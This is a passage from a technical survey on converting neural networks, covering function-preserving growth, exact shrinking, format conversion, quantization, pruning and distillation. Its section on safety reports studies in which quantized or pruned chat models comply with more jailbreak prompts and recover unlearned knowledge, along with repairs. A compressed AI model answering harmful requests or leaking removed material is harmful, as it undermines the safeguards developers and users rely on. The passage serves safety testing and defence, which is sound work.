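| Original | 20 | h₁ | 4 |
| h₁ copied, outgoing weights 2 and 2 | 20 | One copy | 12 |
| h₁ copied, outgoing weights 3 and 1 | 20 | The copy with weight 3 | 8 |
| Cancelling pair added, outgoing weights 5 and −5 | 20 | The neuron with weight 5 | 5 |

A researcher who knows which neurons are copies can remove them together and get 4 again. The original ablation result applies to the group of copies, but not to any single copy. Without a record of the conversion, the researcher would first have to work out which neurons are copies.

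Net2Net inserts a new layer whose weight matrix is the identity, so that it passes on what it receives. This works only if applying the activation function twice gives the same result as applying it once. ReLU has this property, but tanh does not, since tanh(1) is about 0.76 and tanh(0.76) is about 0.64. If the new layer uses batch normalisation, it also rescales activations using statistics from the current batch of inputs. Net2Net sets the layer's parameters to undo this rescaling, but they undo it exactly only for the batch used to set them.

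Network Morphism (Wei et al., 2016) handles functions like tanh by giving the new layer an adjustable activation function that starts as the identity and can gradually become tanh during training. To widen a layer, it sets either the incoming or the outgoing weights of the new neurons to zero.

R2R adds a layer as a residual block, which computes x + z(x), where z is a small network that initially outputs zero. Painter uses cancelling pairs to produce this zero output. Setting z's last weights to zero would also work, but cancelling pairs let z start with arbitrary non-zero weights. The block's final activation function must map zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

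### Enlarging a transformer

A transformer has several dimensions that can be enlarged separately. In *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, Gesmundo and Maile (2023) define six expansions, prove that each preserves the function exactly, and show how to combine them.

| What grows | New weights that must start at zero | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in an MLP | Outgoing weights of the new neurons | None |
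| Number of attention heads | Output weights of the new heads | None |
| Size of each head's value vectors | Output weights for the new entries | None |
| Size of queries and keys, from k to k̂ | Key weights for the new entries | Multiply the key weights by √(k̂/k) |
| Width of the residual stream, from h to ĥ | All weights that write to the new entries, and their normalisation scales | Multiply the normalisation scales by √(h/ĥ) |
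| Number of layers | Final weights of the new layer's attention and MLP, and the MLP's final bias | None |

All other new weights can take any value. The two rescalings correct for steps that depend on how many entries a vector has. Attention divides its scores by √k, so doubling GPT-2's key size from 64 to 128 would raise the divisor from 8 to 11.3 and shrink every score. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of all entries. Adding two zeros to (3, 4) lowers this from 3.54 to 2.5, which would make the normalised values 1.41 times too large.

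HyperCloning, a method from Apple, copies the existing activations instead of adding zeros. Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, double the width of a model by replacing every internal vector x with (x, x) and every weight matrix W with

[ W/2  W/2 ]
[ W/2  W/2 ]

If W is the single number 6 and x is 2, the original layer outputs 12. The doubled layer takes (2, 2) and outputs (12, 12), because each output is 3 × 2 + 3 × 2. The last layer, which produces the logits, takes the wider input but keeps its output size, so its weights become (W/2, W/2) and the logits stay the same. Copying also works well with LayerNorm, because (x, x) has the same mean and variance as x, whereas adding zeros generally changes both.

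Adding random noise to one copy of a weight and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the function, because both halves of the input are equal. If the first row of the doubled layer is (3 + 1, 3 − 1) instead of (3, 3), it computes 4 × 2 + 2 × 2, which is still 12. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) uses this noisy version to enlarge models before training them on additional languages.

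The copying is exact only when the new width is a whole multiple of the old one. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) includes an expansion from 512 to 1,280, which fits two and a half copies, so the result only approximates the source. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) widens an image transformer by 64 dimensions at a time. It gives each new head the query, key and value weights of an existing head and initial output weights of zero, and it extends the embeddings by repeating their first 64 entries. Repeating only some entries generally changes the mean and variance that LayerNorm computes, so anyone using such a method should compare the outputs before and after.

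### What further training does

All these equalities hold at the moment of conversion, but the first training step usually breaks them. For example, the network y = 4h₁ + 2h₂ and its widened version both output 20 at x = (3, 1). Suppose the correct output is higher, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights, raising each by 0.01 times its neuron's activation. In the original, the weights become 4.04 and 2.02, and the output rises to 20.20. In the widened network, the weight on each copy of h₁ rises from 2 to 2.04, so their combined weight is 4.08 and the output rises to 20.36. The widened network's output changes more because each copy's weight increases by as much as the single original weight did.

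The copies also receive identical updates, so without randomness they would stay identical and waste the added capacity. Samragh and colleagues found that the copied weights drifted apart during training in most layers. They suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, may be the reason. In R2R, the two neurons of a pair have outgoing weights of opposite sign, so their incoming weights move in opposite directions from the first step. When a new neuron's outgoing weights start at zero, its incoming weights can't change until the outgoing weights have changed.

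Samragh and colleagues enlarged models from three open families, OPT, Pythia and OLMo, to between 1.3 and 2.9 billion parameters. The enlarged models reached the final accuracy of randomly initialised models 2.2 to 4 times faster. This comparison leaves out the training of the source models, which for OLMo used 2.4 trillion tokens. The enlarged OLMo model got worse at first, which Samragh and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting, then recovered with more training.

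Starting from the same function doesn't guarantee equally good results after training. Samragh and colleagues compared four function-preserving ways of filling in the larger matrices, and the one that put W on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere improved accuracy least. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* reports that another growth method, SZP, had a lower loss than HyperCloning at every level of compute tested. When a model was enlarged from 77 to 287 million parameters, for example, the loss was 3.14 with SZP and 4.18 with HyperCloning. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) examines how to choose among several widened models when there is only enough compute for a little further training.

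Some popular growth methods don't preserve the function. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking, which repeats a model's whole sequence of layers, works well in practice even though it changes the function. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) enlarges mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, and reports that the immediate drop in accuracy tends to be smaller after widening than after adding layers.

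A developer who only wants a low final loss may therefore not need exact preservation. It matters more for interpretability, for instance if researchers want to grow a large model around a small one they already understand. Even then, exact preservation guarantees only that the large model starts with the small one's behaviour, so they would have to test their explanation again after training.

### Exact shrinking

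Shrinking a network without changing its function means reversing one of these expansions, which is possible only if the network contains the right kind of redundancy. A model newly expanded by HyperCloning has this redundancy. Samragh and colleagues found that half the singular values of its weight matrices were zero, so the matrices used only half of their available dimensions. After training, the singular values resembled those of a model trained from random weights, and exact conversion back to the smaller model was no longer possible.

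Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, give a general rule for merging neurons, adapted from lumpability. Lumpability is a condition under which one can merge states of a Markov chain (a random process that moves between states) and still calculate its long-run behaviour exactly. Two ReLU neurons in the same layer can merge if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. For example, ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂) is always three times ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If their outgoing weights are 2 and 4, one can delete the first neuron and raise the second's outgoing weight to 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. The method needs no data or retraining, and an algorithm can find all such merges in time proportional to the number of weights.

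The rule doesn't extend to a neuron whose incoming weights are the sum of two others' weights. Suppose two neurons have values of 3 and −1 before the ReLU, and a third always has their sum, which is 2 here. The third neuron outputs 2, but the first two output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Ressi and colleagues show that replacing the third neuron with the other two is exact only for inputs on which the first two values have the same sign or one of them is zero.

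To test the method, Ressi and colleagues had to create the redundancy. They trained small networks, mainly on images of handwritten digits, overwrote most of one layer's weights with combinations of the remaining ones, and retrained the other layers to recover the accuracy. When they forced the weights in that layer to be positive, they could remove every redundant neuron without changing the output, which cut one network from 205,856 to 116,144 parameters. But positive weights prevent the neurons from switching off, so the layer acts linearly. When the weights could have either sign, accuracy fell quickly as they removed neurons.

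Trained networks rarely contain exactly proportional neurons. In GPT-2 small, an MLP neuron has 768 incoming weights and a bias, and because GELU doesn't allow rescaling, all 769 numbers would have to be the same in both neurons. Training from random initial values has no particular tendency to produce such a match. Ressi and colleagues suggest that linear dependence would be easier to find after quantization, when weights can take only a few values.

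Other exact reductions are possible when the inputs have a limited range. If x₁ always lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − 5) is always zero and can be deleted, while ReLU(x₁ + 5) always equals x₁ + 5 and can be folded into the next layer. An exact conversion requires proof that the neuron is always active or always inactive over the whole range. Checking a sample of inputs justifies only an approximate conversion, which is why most pruning is approximate.

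### Rewriting a ReLU network with fewer layers

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each, because every neuron is either off or passes its value on unchanged. The network y = 4h₁ + 2h₂ has four regions:

| h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 6x₁ + 2x₂ |
| On | Off | 4x₁ + 4x₂ |
| Off | On | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Off | Off | 0 |

At (3, 1), both neurons are on and the first formula gives 18 + 2 = 20. A complete list of regions and formulas describes the network exactly, however many layers it has.

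Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, turn this list into a network with three hidden layers. The first layer passes the input along and measures how far it is on the wrong side of each boundary. The second adds up these violations for each region, so that the total is zero only for the region that contains the input. The third computes every region's linear formula, subtracts infinity times that region's total from it, and keeps the one formula that remains. The weights have to be infinite because an input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, where the violation is too small for any fixed finite weight to suppress the wrong formula. Standard floating-point arithmetic treats infinity times zero as undefined, so a program has to handle that case separately.

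The shallow network can be very large. With n inputs, m outputs, k boundary conditions and p regions, its hidden layers have up to 2n + k, 2n + p and 2pm neurons. For the two-neuron example, that makes eight neurons in each of three layers. Finding the regions also takes a lot of computation, since even 64 neurons have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ on-off combinations. Villani and Schoots propose an algorithm that rules out many combinations early, and they cite evidence that trained networks use far fewer than the maximum, but they ran it only on small networks. *From Deep to Shallow* (2017) similarly shows that a deep ReLU network can be reduced to a single hidden layer of a more general type, and that the number of linear units grows rapidly as layers are removed. Neither result applies to GPT-2, because its attention and GELU neurons aren't piecewise linear.

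*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) gives up exactness to produce a smaller network, which computes a different function from the original. The method collects linear formulas from a trained network, uses them as the neurons of a single hidden layer, and fits new output weights by logistic regression. The new network performed about as well as the original in initial tests, including one on home-lending data from Wells Fargo. Knauth argues that a single hidden layer is easier to read because each neuron has one fixed boundary, whereas in a deep network the boundaries of later neurons depend on which earlier ones are on.

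An exact shallow version may reveal little about how the source network works. Villani and Schoots point out that, with a fixed ordering of regions and boundaries, their method converts all networks that compute the same function into the same shallow network. The method can therefore test whether two networks compute the same function, but the shallow network doesn't preserve differences in the steps they use. It shows which formula applies to each input, but not which intermediate quantities the source computed.

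### Changing the file format

Moving a model between programs should be the easiest exact conversion, since it mostly involves renaming and reshaping weights. GPT-2, for example, stores the query, key and value weights of a layer in one matrix of 768 × 2,304, and another program may expect three separate matrices of 768 × 768. Mistakes can be hard to notice. If someone swaps the rows and columns of a square matrix, its shape stays the same, so the program runs without an error but produces wrong outputs.

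The converter also has to translate each operation into operations that the new format supports. For example, one PyTorch operation returns both the largest value in a row and its position, while ONNX uses two. Jajal and colleagues found that 74% of the failures in their sample of 200 reported issues arose at this stage. Crashes were the most common symptom, at 56%.

Researchers ran converters on real models and on synthetic ones built from random combinations of operations. The converted model's outputs differed from the original's for about 1% of the real models and 9% of the synthetic ones. Of the 320 synthetic models with wrong outputs, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in the correctly converted ones. The individual operations didn't explain the failures, since the converters handled nearly all of them correctly in other models. The converters' own test suites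 contained very few of these sequences, so a model with an unusual design needs more careful checking than a standard one.

These counts depend on the tolerance, because a correct conversion may change the order of a calculation and therefore its rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a mismatch, following a rule for PyTorch's exporter. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding alone could exceed this limit, and some of the mismatches may have been harmless. The tool that generated their synthetic models uses a tolerance of 10⁻³.

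*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured whether such differences change a model's decisions. Rane converted four image classifiers and a sentiment classifier with several converters and compared each result with the original on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit arithmetic changed any top answer. With no changes in 7,854 images, the true rate of changed answers for an image classifier is probably below 0.04%. The largest difference in any logit was 0.0045, 45,000 times the tolerance that Jajal and colleagues used. A difference of that size could reverse the top two answers only if their logits were less than 0.009 apart.

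The default settings of TensorRT, Nvidia's converter, did change some answers. They allow a format called TF32, which keeps fewer digits in multiplications, and with it one classifier gave a different answer on 9 of the 7,854 images. A developer could easily mistake this for a 32-bit conversion. Rane also found five defects while following the converters' documented instructions. In two cases the conversion finished normally and the error appeared only when the program tried to load the model.

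To check a converted model, a developer should prepare the inputs once and give both versions the same numbers, as Rane did, so that differences in preparing the text or images don't look like conversion errors. The developer should compare the logits, not just the top answers. If the logits differ by more than rounding can explain, the developer can compare the activations layer by layer. A swapped matrix, for example, would make the activations differ only from the layer that contains it onward.

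## Lowering precision or removing parts: what changes besides the score

Most conversions people use to reduce a model's memory or compute needs, such as quantization and pruning, are approximate. Developers usually accept the converted model if its benchmark scores or perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) stay close to the original's. But other properties can change, and researchers have measured several.

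### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, the converter chooses a step size for a group of weights, divides each weight by it and stores the nearest whole number. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses the step

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

where b is the number of bits. For the weights below, the step at 4 bits is 0.70/7 = 0.10.

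| Weight | Divided by step | Stored | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Suppose these weights multiply the input (1, 2, 3, 1). The original dot product is 0.70 − 0.64 + 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.64, and the rounded one is 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.60 + 0 = 0.70. The difference of 0.06 is the sum of each weight's error times its input. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the errors cancel and both versions give 0.60, so the same rounding can change the output for one input and leave it unchanged for another.

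At 8 bits the step would be about 0.0055, and rounding could move a weight by at most 0.003, compared with 0.05 at 4 bits. A single large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 2.1, the step at 4 bits would be 0.30, and the weight of 0.18 would be rounded to 0.30. Many formats therefore use small groups. The main 4-bit format tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) uses groups of 64 weights, and the extra numbers stored for each group bring the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Other formats give sensitive parts of the network more bits. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that a mixed 4-bit format of this kind generally stayed closer to the original network than a uniform format of similar size.

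Some methods round the activations as well as the weights. According to *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026), 8-bit activations add about as much error as 4-bit weights. Using 8 bits for both did more damage to search results than using 4 bits for the weights alone, so the number of bits in a model's name can be misleading.

### How calibration moves the error

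More advanced methods use calibration, which means they run sample text through the model, record the activations and choose the rounding that changes each layer's output least on that text. If the sample text mostly produced inputs like (1, 2, 3, 1), a calibrated method might store the last weight as −0.10, even though zero is closer to the weight's original value.

| Input | Original | Nearest rounding | Calibrated rounding |
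|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 1) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The calibrated version is more accurate on the first input and less accurate on the second. GPTQ, a widely used method, similarly adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for errors from those it has already rounded. AWQ, another common method, chooses scales that protect the weights with the most influence on the model's output for the calibration text.

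The calibration text is usually general prose. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used 128 passages of 512 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Such text contains few requests that a chat model should refuse, so the method gives little weight to errors on those requests.

### Removing weights, neurons, heads and layers

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. Magnitude pruning picks the smallest ones. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) uses Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. In the example above, magnitude pruning would remove 0.18 before −0.32. If the third input were typically three times as large as the second, Wanda would remove −0.32 first, because 0.32 × 1 is less than 0.18 × 3.

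Unstructured pruning leaves the matrices the same shape, so the model runs faster only with software and hardware that can skip zeros. Structured pruning removes whole components and makes the matrices smaller. Deleting one MLP neuron from GPT-2 small removes a row of W₁, a bias and a column of W₂, or 1,537 numbers. Deleting an attention head removes its share of the query, key, value and output matrices, or 196,608 weights. Deleting a layer means passing the residual stream directly to the next layer.

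Structured pruning can do severe damage because the remaining parts were trained to work with the ones removed. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 by magnitude without retraining it. Removing 30% of the attention heads raised its perplexity on simple stories from 11.5 to 23.4, and removing 30% of the MLP neurons raised it to 74.6. Removing 70% of the neurons raised it to 18,934.

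A short period of retraining usually follows, so that the remaining weights can compensate. For example, the small network y = 4h₁ + 2h₂ from the previous section outputs 20 at (3, 1), where h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 2. Without h₂ it outputs 16. If h₂ is about half of h₁ on most of the training data, retraining will raise the weight on h₁ to about 5, which restores the output of 20. But at (1, 1), where h₂ is zero, the original outputs 8 and the retrained network outputs 10. Retraining recovers the usual behaviour by a different calculation, so the two networks' outputs differ wherever h₂ is not close to half of h₁.

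### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original models', but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused a negligible number of flips. Removing more of a model's last layers also steadily increased flips, while accuracy barely changed.

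Rounding turns almost as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this gap averaged 0.76 for Llama-2-70B when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so rounding changes wrong answers more easily. In one 4-bit version, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. Suppose a model with these rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them and changes 53 wrong ones, and if 40% of those changes reach the right option, it gains 21. Its score falls by only 0.9 percentage points, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

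Later measurements show the same pattern. When Qamar and colleagues converted Teuken-7B to 4 bits, its accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning went from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 89 of its 1,838 answers (4.84%) flipped.

Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals to find out which statistic best predicts how often the most likely token changes. The best was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), it is 0.1. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 0.1 implies a change at about one position in ten. KL divergence had no such fixed conversion, and the same KL could mean up to four times as many changed tokens on one model and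 text as on another. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports that KL consistently predicts how many answers change, but predicts whether the score goes up or down only under some conditions.

Flips matter less to someone whose application closely resembles the benchmark. But Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips also wrote clearly worse replies in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4. Losses can also be narrow. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that some 4-bit models with up to four billion parameters could no longer define rare words that they still used in their writing.

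### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, measured how often harmful requests succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. With the same sampling settings before and after, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate from 29.8% to 37.1% for Llama and from 9.4% to 15.2% for Gemma. Llama's score for conversation quality fell only from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10. The increase depended heavily on the sampling settings, ranging from 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points for Llama. Harmful examples in the data used for quantization raised the rates much further, so developers need to check that data. The 8-bit copy of Llama had a rate of 35.5%, close to that of the 4-bit copy. This is surprising because 8-bit rounding changes the weights so little, and something other than rounding may explain part of the increase.

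Kaya's results suggest that quantization can either strengthen or weaken a model's safety, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that every method they tested weakened it. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and registered the main predictions in advance. On 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusals), Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused harmless requests written in the same style more often, so it had become more inclined to refuse in general. In a separate test of how easily a refusal can be bypassed, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

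Kaya tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights or replacing them with random noise of equal size. The average effect over several attempts was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the change, and applying half of the real errors produced roughly half of it. The change therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, not just their size. A different 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. Copies with the same number of bits can differ in safety, so a test of one is weak evidence about another.

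Kaya also made 8-bit copies as a control. Their overall rates did not shift, but the verdict on the reply changed for 3% to 10% of prompts in the bypass test. So finding a few prompts that only the compressed copy answers does not show that compression made the model less safe.

Pruning can do more damage than quantization. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B. Under magnitude pruning, the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from 16% to 60%. Under Wanda pruning, that share was 17%, but the share for requests with an added attack string rose from 9% to 24%, an increase that testing only plain requests would have missed.

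### Removed knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is further training that makes a model forget particular material, such as a copyrighted book. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding the model's weights can undo it. With unlearning methods that also try to keep the model useful, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

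In one case, the material to be unlearned was the Harry Potter novels. The original model scored 99.8 on a measure of word-for-word recall, and unlearning reduced this to 13.0. The unlearned model scored 12.4 after 8-bit quantization but 75.6 after 4-bit quantization, not far below the 85.3 that the original model scored at 4 bits. The unlearned model's knowledge of related material, which unlearning had damaged, also recovered.

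This happens because unlearning changes the weights very little, to avoid harming the model's other abilities. Suppose it lowers the weight of 0.18 in the earlier example to 0.17. At 4 bits both values round to 0.20, so the change disappears, but at 8 bits they are stored as 33 and 31, so it survives. *QUAIL* (2026) found that with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights have the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. On a set of news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, which use calibration, brought back about as much of the unlearned knowledge as plain rounding did.

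Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes, but only to the modules most involved in the knowledge to be removed. With one unlearning method, this lowered the 4-bit recall score for the novels from 66.0 to zero, but the model also lost some related knowledge. With another, it ruined the model's scores on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reproduces the problem on Llama-2-7B and proposes confining the unlearning to a compact update added to the weights.

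With other recent unlearning methods, less of the removed knowledge returns after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though its models lose some usefulness at 4. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the recall score for news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 at 4 bits, whereas a 4-bit model retrained without those articles scored 20.1. Quantization therefore doesn't have to bring the knowledge back, but testing at full precision can't rule out that it will.

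### Whether interpretability findings survive

Researchers usually find probes, features and circuits in the full-precision model, while users may be running a compressed copy. Probes transfer well across small numerical changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) moved probes between numerical formats and batch sizes, and the format used in training made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. These changes are much smaller than 4-bit rounding, so the result doesn't show that a probe will work on a 4-bit copy.

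Duan tested SAE features by applying one fixed SAE to a model before and after rounding and comparing each feature's activations on the same 500,000 tokens. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
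| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the features had changed. At 6 bits, all the features that failed the test still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded them without destroying them. Features that never activated strongly were the most vulnerable. The 4-bit figure probably overstates the damage in a typical 4-bit product, because Duan used one step size for all of a neuron's incoming weights, which is coarser than using one for each group of 64.

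Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and found that SAEs from the original models worked only slightly worse than new ones trained on the pruned models. Their conclusion seems more optimistic than Duan's, but they mainly measured how well the SAE as a whole rebuilds the activations and separates concepts, whereas Duan measured whether each feature activates on the same tokens as before. An SAE can rebuild a vector well from a somewhat different combination of features, so someone using a single feature as an alarm needs a test like Duan's.

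Chhabra and Khalili computed the steering direction that controls refusal in each compressed model. In every case, removing it suppressed refusals and adding it caused them. Quantization left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original (1 means the same direction), while pruned models ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. Part of this gap may come from the method, which picks the best layer and token position separately for each model. Among the pruned models, only the one with a similarity of 0.90 kept both the original layer and position. A preserved direction doesn't guarantee preserved behaviour. Kaya found that rounding moved activations along the refusal direction both in copies that refused differently and in copies that didn't.

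Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied how removing parts of GPT-2 affects the circuit that completes the Mary and John sentences. The intact model completed 94.8% of their 300 sentences correctly. After they removed half the attention heads by magnitude, the main groups of heads in the circuit contributed nothing and accuracy fell to 45.7%, close to guessing between the two names. When they instead removed 30% of the MLP neurons, all 26 heads in the circuit remained, but accuracy fell to 17.7%. The heads that normally copy "Mary" were now copying "John". One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one.

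Checking that the circuit's heads were still there would not have revealed the problem. Perplexity was also misleading. This model's perplexity was 74.6, better than the 140.1 of a model with 30% of its heads removed at random, but the randomly pruned model did better on the task, getting 36.4% of the sentences right. Testing the model on the task itself would have exposed the failure. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not retrain their pruned models, so their results don't show how often such an inversion would persist in a pruned model that a company might release.

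### Repairs

One repair is to calibrate on the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Chhabra and Khalili ran Wanda twice on each model, calibrating once on general instructions and once on harmful requests that the original had refused. Another of their repairs, AIRD, slightly strengthens the refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model. Chen and colleagues kept the weights they identified as most important for safety at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

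| Repair | Original model | Compressed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating on refused requests, Llama-2 (Chhabra and Khalili) | 9% | 24% | 13% |
| Calibrating on refused requests, Llama-3 (Chhabra and Khalili) | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| AIRD, Llama-2 (Chhabra and Khalili) | 9% | 24% | about 14% |
| Keeping safety-critical weights at 16 bits, Llama-2 (Chen and colleagues) | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% |

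The calibration results were measured on requests from the same collection as the calibration data, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of request. The Llama-2 model calibrated on refusals also did worse on a set of hard science questions, scoring 36.0% against 40.5% for the one calibrated on general instructions. AIRD changed scores on five such benchmarks by no more than two points.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the compressed model to prefer the original's replies to its own. This took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor and cut the share of successful attacks on a 4-bit Llama-2 from 42.2% to 1.8%. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no special safety data. During quantization, it makes the model more like its safety-trained original and less like the earlier version without safety training.

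### Retesting a converted model

A developer should treat each compressed copy as a new model and compare it with the original on every property that matters. Changing the format, calibration text or conversion software produces a different copy, which needs its own test. Kaya recommends giving both models the same prompts and testing an 8-bit copy alongside them, to show how much the replies vary when the overall rate has not changed. The prompts should include harmless requests, since a copy that refuses everything would pass a test of only harmful ones. After unlearning, the developer must test recall on the version that users will receive.

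The computation required is modest. Kaya's jailbreak test used 400 prompts with replies of up to 128 tokens, or at most about 51,000 tokens per copy, and the original's replies can be reused for each new copy. The 400 prompts were enough to measure the change in Llama to within about four percentage points. Measuring it to within one point would take roughly 6,000 prompts, because uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size.

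Judging the replies takes more work. Kaya used a language model as the judge, but in the bypass test it agreed with human labels on only 78% to 90% of replies, and checking the judge meant labelling 800 replies by hand. Interpretability tools take less work to retest because the original model's readings serve as the reference. A researcher can run the old probe or SAE on the original and converted models with the same text, and needs to train a new one only if the readings disagree.

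## Replacing the architecture part by part, and how conversion differs from distillation

Quantization and pruning keep the source model's basic design. If a conversion changes the design, for example by replacing attention with a recurrent layer, the target needs new weights. One way to get them is distillation, with the source as teacher and the target as student. Another is to replace the source's parts one at a time and train each new part to do what the old one did. Many methods combine the two.

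### Learning from softened outputs

The teacher and the student process the same inputs, and training moves the student's output distribution towards the teacher's. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the standard loss, which Hinton and others proposed in 2015:

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_teacher

L_teacher = −τ² Σ pᵢ(τ) ln qᵢ(τ)

L_label is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, and α sets how much it counts. The p's and q's are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after dividing their logits by a temperature τ. A temperature above 1 softens a distribution, meaning it moves probability from the top answer to the others. Here is an example with three candidate tokens for the Mary and John sentence.

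| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student's logit | Student, τ = 1 | Student, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| John | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| the | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.307 |

Training on the correct answer alone would raise the student's logit for "Mary" and lower the other two. Training on the teacher's probabilities also raises the logit for "John", because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The student therefore also learns how likely each wrong answer is according to the teacher.

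Softening strengthens this signal. The gradient on each logit is the temperature τ times the difference between the two softened probabilities. For "John" this is 0.027 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.12 at a temperature of 2. At very high temperatures, the loss behaves like the squared difference between the logits, so every answer counts equally, however unlikely.

A teacher language model can score each token of a fixed text, or it can write the text itself. If it writes the text, the student can be trained on that text alone, without the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

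### How closely students match their teachers

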